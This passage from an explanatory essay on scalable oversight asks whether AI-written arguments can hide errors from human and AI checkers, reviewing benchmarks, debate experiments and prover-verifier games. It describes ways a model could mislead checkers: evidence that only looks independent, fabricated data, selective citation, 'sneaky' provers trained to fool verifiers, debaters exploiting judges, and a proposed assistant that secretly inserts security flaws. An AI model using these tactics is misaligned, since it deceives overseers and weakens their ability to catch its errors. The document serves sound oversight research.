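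A small change in an average can change the yes-or-no verdict based on it. In 2013 Ryan Zarychanski and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, on a starch solution that hospitals gave to critically ill patients. Patients who received it were 7 percent more likely to die than those who received other fluids, a result on the border of statistical significance. Seven of the trials came from an investigator whose later research was retracted for misconduct. Excluding those trials, which included only 590 of the 10,880 patients, raised the figure to 9 percent and made it clearly significant. The estimate hardly moved, but it had been so close to the threshold that a small change affected the verdict.

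### Evidence that only looks separate

In the last row of the table, all 25 results are wrong by the same amount and agree with each other as well as untampered results would. A shared source of error can cause this without anyone falsifying 25 results. In 1913, Robert Millikan published a measurement of the electron's charge that averaged the results from dozens of oil drops. Every calculation used the same wrong value for the viscosity of air, which made the answer about 0.6 percent too low, several times the error Millikan had allowed for. Measuring more drops would not have corrected this. Physicists found the mistake about two decades later, after an X-ray method gave a different answer.

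Even a weak correlation between the errors in different results removes most of the benefit of adding more results. If N results have equally large random errors and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average is only as precise as the average of N/(1 + (N−1)r) independent results. With r = 0.1, averaging 25 results is about as precise as averaging seven independent ones, and adding more can never make the average more precise than that of ten independent results.

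Counting reports from one source as independent can greatly inflate a checker's confidence. Suppose a checker starts with even odds on a claim and receives ten reports, each four times as likely to appear if the claim is true. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to about a million to one. If all ten come from one dataset, the odds are only four to one. UK AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by supplying many pieces of evidence that seem independent but come from the same source.

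Statistical tests on the evidence can't rule out that a model invented all of it. If one-way functions exist, an author can expand one short secret into many datasets that no efficient checker can tell from independently random ones. A model that invents all its evidence could therefore make the pieces look as independent as it likes. The first premise of the argument for undetectable errors holds here, unless the checker can find out where the data came from.

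A model can also mislead by selecting from evidence that is real and independent. If 100 honest studies test a useless treatment and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about five will appear to show that it works. A model can cite those five accurately and leave out the other 95. A checker who examines only the five will find nothing wrong with them. To catch the omission, the checker needs a list of studies compiled before the results were known, or has to search for studies without the model's help.

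Asking other models to review the evidence adds less assurance than it seems to, because AI reviewers can share the same blind spots. For this reason, *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating textbooks into Lean, requires a human expert to approve every statement used in its tests. Human reviewers have shared biases too. Models from different companies, or a person and a model, are more likely to make different mistakes, but their agreement doesn't show how independent they are.

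UK AISI lists how to judge independence as an open problem, and suspects that experimental evidence and abstract argument will need different definitions of it. It also asks whether debate or a similar method could settle disputes about independence. If the method itself needed independent evidence to be reliable, the checker would have to find a narrower question that it could answer directly, such as whether two laboratories used the same calibration sample.

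### What makes a domain resistant

Four features make planted errors hard to hide, and a domain can be resistant without all four. For example, one wrong step invalidates a formal proof, but anyone can check each step.

- **Local checkability:** a fixed rule decides whether each small part is right, given only a few other parts. Reading everything is then enough, and a longer argument just takes longer to read.
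- **Redundancy:** the conclusion survives a few false parts, so a damaging error must be large or widespread. This protects the checker only if the parts come from different sources.
- **Little freedom of choice:** the task has one right answer, or a public rule generates the object, so the author can't select a version that suits them.
- **Cheap independent re-derivation:** someone else can reach the answer by another route, without using the author's data or tools, for less than an undetected error would cost.

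## Informal argument: what experiments with human and AI checkers show

A legal opinion or a policy paper has no proof-checking kernel to test its steps, and its readers can seldom repeat the measurements behind it, so they rely on judgment and miss many errors. But an error that today's checkers miss isn't necessarily undetectable. Mathematicians missed the flaw in Kempe's map-colouring proof until Heawood found it. An error is undetectable only if it would get past every checker with realistic resources, including better checkers than anyone has tried.

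Experiments can better distinguish undetectable errors from missed ones by measuring how the detection rate changes as the checker becomes more capable or gets more computing time. A single rate isn't enough. If the rate keeps rising, earlier checkers had merely missed the errors. If it stays flat while ability and time increase many times over, the errors may be undetectable for checkers of that kind. The comparison also has to include false alarms, because a checker that rejects every argument catches every error.

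### Arguments in which experts marked the errors

For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues collected long answers to hard questions, some sound and some flawed, with expert notes on what was wrong. The errors came from several sources:

- **Medicine.** The researchers chose mostly exam questions that a version of GPT-4 got wrong. Clinicians then explained the mistakes in its answers, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.
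- **Science.** Experts, most of them with PhDs, revised wrong solutions so that the errors might fool a non-expert who could search the internet.
- **Mathematics and related subjects.** GPT-4 corrupted correct solutions, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand.
- **Programming.** GPT-4 put bugs into working programs, and the researchers kept those it then failed to recognise as flawed. It also wrote arguments about whether each program worked, and programmers marked the mistakes in them.

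A further collection covers law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar.

The table shows how often a checker identified the specific error in a flawed argument. Another model judged this by comparing the checker's explanation with the expert's. The "best model" column gives the highest score in Recchia and colleagues' 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, which added newer models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.

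| Flawed arguments about | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Best model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5% | 30% | 54% | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Science | 31% | 41% | 65% | 62% | 69% | not tested |
| Mathematics and related subjects | 48% | 52% | 64% | 75% | 87% | not tested |
| Programs, with a wrong verdict | 33% | 45% | 61% | 60% | 77% | 60% |
| Programs, with a right verdict for wrong reasons | 7% | 9% | 19% | 24% | 40% | 26% |

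Every row shows a difference between checkers. In medicine, the best model could identify most of the errors that a single clinician missed. The science scores may be close to their practical limit, because even when Recchia and colleagues showed o3 the correct solution next to the flawed one, it named the same first error as the expert only 79 percent of the time.

Every checker except Llama 3.3 70B did worst on the bottom row. Recchia and colleagues think errors are easier to find when the final answer is wrong. That would make sense, because a checker that can work out the right answer can detect that something is wrong and keep looking. Often nobody can independently work out the answer to a question of policy or planning, so the bottom row may be a better guide to such arguments than the other rows. But the human experts often disagreed about these cases too, so some of the apparent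 misses may be differences of opinion about what the error was.

False alarms also fell but remained common. On the science questions, o3-mini rejected 96 percent of the flawed solutions and nearly 45 percent of the sound ones, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 0.49. The sum is 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1 for guessing. o3-mini correctly located the first error in only 62 percent of the flawed solutions.

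A collection like this can't contain an error that nobody noticed. If every clinician overlooked a flaw in a medical answer, the answer key omits it. Planting errors avoids that problem because whoever planted them knows where they are.

### Errors planted in research papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and to two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, found 71 errors, and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93.

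The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. From one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader should wonder whether the researchers tried many measures and reported only those that worked. No system raised the issue, though Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have. A checklist that included this question would probably have exposed the omission, so the error was detectable.

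Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to spot that the benchmark was useless, so Litvak made the later ones subtler. The 71 percent therefore partly reflects how hard Litvak made the test, and it doesn't measure how many errors AI reviewers miss in ordinary papers. Another model did the scoring, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of subjects, from computational complexity to genomics. One model proposed changes that would make a paper wrong, and another filtered out those that looked like typos or did no harm. The researchers then compared two ways of reviewing. In the simpler one, a model read the whole paper in response to a single prompt. In the other, it went through the paper passage by passage and kept a running summary of definitions and claims. The table shows the share of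 planted errors that four of the models found in 24 papers.

| Model | Single prompt | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 33% |

Detection improves with a stronger model and a more thorough reading. DeepSeek's cheaper model, reading passage by passage, found nearly as many errors as GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Pooling six models' results raised the share of errors found to 83 percent.

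Some of the remaining 17 percent may not be errors. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of the planted changes, they judged 33 to be real errors, two harmless and five ambiguous. The best system found only 47 percent of the small changes to formulas, although a reader can catch those by looking at a single equation. This group includes changed numbers, which accounted for many of the doubtful cases.

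Neither study measured how many of the reviewers' other complaints were mistaken. On its ordinary setting, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors. Many of the other comments may have pointed to real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to read about 70 comments per paper to find out. Nguyen and colleagues also offered their passage-by-passage system to the public. Users disliked 283 of its comments, most often, in 109 cases, because the comment described a problem that didn't exist.

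### More time or a different checker

Running the same model again may not catch more errors. Litvak gave the papers to the general-purpose models three times, and the repeats found nothing new. If a model had an independent 71 percent chance of finding each error on each attempt, three attempts would find about 98 of the 100 errors. Instead, the models seem to have missed the same errors every time.

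More attempts may not help a single model find more errors. But other systems found 22 of the 29 errors that the best model missed, so those 22 were hidden only from that model. A convincing test for undetectable errors needs several different kinds of checker, each with time to search in different ways.

A checker's instructions also affect how many errors it finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 errors in manuscripts. The models found 12 percent of the errors with an ordinary request for a review and 22 percent with a prompt that told them to verify the contents.

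*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) combined several prompts that each told a model to look for errors in a different way. With this combination, two open-weight models accepted substantially fewer faulty proofs. The strictest of the individual prompts let few errors through but also led the models to reject more sound proofs. A checker can always catch more errors by rejecting more proofs, so a higher detection rate is an improvement only if false alarms don't rise correspondingly.

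### Authors that want the error to pass

The errors in these studies were either honest mistakes or planted ones whose authors weren't competing against a particular strong checker. OpenAI had already trained models for that kind of competition in 2024, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues. The researchers trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. It earned rewards for convincing a smaller model, called the verifier, with correct solutions as a "helpful" prover and with wrong solutions as a "sneaky" prover. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

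Over successive rounds, competition made the verifier harder to fool, but it also made the sneaky prover's errors more convincing to humans, who had not had the verifier's training. People with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Recchia and colleagues note that the clearer solutions were also somewhat less accurate, a loss that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses.

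A more recent test used newer models but didn't train them to deceive. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the right answers to 198 difficult science questions but defended wrong ones to a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It fooled Haiku 12 times. When the instructions also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that its defence had to stay convincing, it succeeded 18 times, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the attempts failed against this weaker checker, but a model trained to deceive and given many attempts might do better. Haiku could also work out some answers for itself, which checkers of informal arguments often can't do.

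People are easier to mislead on subjects they don't know. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. They had about half of the human judges start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, taking three short turns each.

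Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, but 42 percent still chose the false statement after hearing somebody argue against it. When a single AI adviser argued for one side and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not improve. The effect of debate on AI judges varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the fall may have been due to chance.

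Adding more judges of the same kind risked losing correct answers. When similar judges discussed a question, a minority gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In groups that mixed different kinds of judge, the pattern reversed.

### Critics that help a weaker judge

Developers often train models by rewarding answers that a judge approves, so a judge that approves flawed answers teaches the model to produce more of them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied whether a critic could prevent this. A strong model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its answer. A critic, free to agree or disagree, gave its opinion, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right.

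The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge and compared debate with a version that had no critic. They scored the judges on a scale of 0 to 100 that gave right and wrong answers equal weight. With a critic, three judges scored about 14 to 16 points higher, mostly because they approved fewer wrong answers. The other two judges improved by no more than chance would explain.

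The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement had no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. But if this pattern holds, a model only as capable as the one that planted the errors would be a poor critic for catching them, at least when the judge is equally capable.

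Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried cooperation instead. Two models that disagree look for the point that causes their disagreement, and either may change its answer. A weaker model then gives the final answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, this method produced the right answer 62 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a debate in which neither side could concede. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are sincere, so their results concern honest errors, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would endanger either method.

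Training models to debate has had mixed results. Carro and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026. Wells and others found that debate training improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and others found that it reduced such exploitation compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models in prover-estimator debate, the method designed to stop debaters from benefiting from obfuscated arguments. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou attribute this to the training process as well as the models' size, but both debaters started from a model with about a billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about what much larger models would learn.

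### Answers that survive every objection so far

People who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge one specific objection to it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to compare models. Each of eight models wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven models then tried the same question. The model that wrote the question could challenge their answers by pointing to a specific error, such as a failed step or a counterexample. An answer counted as correct if no challenge succeeded.

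Other models ruled on the challenges, and people settled the cases where those models disagreed. This took about 90 hours of human work for 2,464 answers. The resulting rankings agreed well with the models' results in three mathematics competitions. Judging a challenge was much easier than answering the question. When the researchers used each model as the judge, its rulings matched the human ones 87 to 93 percent of the time, and even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering, was within that range.

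An obfuscated argument could pass this test, because its critics can't point to the false step. Marro and colleagues let a critic object that an answer leaves out steps and is too obscure to verify, and the answer's author loses if the objection succeeds. This pushes authors to write answers that are easier to check, but it doesn't help against an argument that spells out every step and has too many to check.

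Marro and colleagues acknowledge that later critics may refute an answer that today's critics could not. Agreement with competition results also doesn't show how many of the accepted answers were wrong. Measuring that would require questions whose answers have been established in another way.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured whether a model can write false arguments that equally capable models cannot fault however long they search. The existing experiments mostly use fixed errors while the checkers improve, and the result could be different if authors and checkers improve together. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. A rising detection rate on old errors doesn't show whether the improvement in criticism outweighs the added difficulty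 of criticising new answers.

A direct test would give one model questions with known answers and train it to defend false ones. Equally capable models would then check a mix of those arguments and sound ones, using ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much computing time as the author. If they got better at telling the two apart with each increase, the errors would be hard to find but not undetectable. If they never did much better than guessing, that would be evidence that the errors were undetectable, though only by those checkers. Rewarding the author for locating its own flaw would help to distinguish an obfuscated argument from one whose author knows where the flaw is.

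Such a test would need, among other things, a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed with obfuscated arguments. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers for one, but nobody appears to have published it. The three dishonest argument trees from the physics debates are too few, and in *FindTheFlaws* an expert or the error's author has already identified each flaw. Questions about factoring large numbers would qualify in theory, but arguments about them don't resemble ordinary advice.

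Such a dataset would be difficult to build, because the people building it would have to know that each conclusion was false without knowing where the argument failed. They would also need evidence that capable models had searched for the flaw without success. The dataset could go out of date quickly, because a stronger model might find the flaw, so each entry would have to record which models had tried and for how long.

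UK AISI also wants realistic problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse, and knew of no earlier work that supplied them. For software, it proposes giving people a coding assistant and sometimes secretly replacing it with a version that inserts security flaws when it expects them to go undetected. This would measure how often planted errors go unnoticed in ordinary use, when the checker has other work to do and no reason to suspect a particular file.
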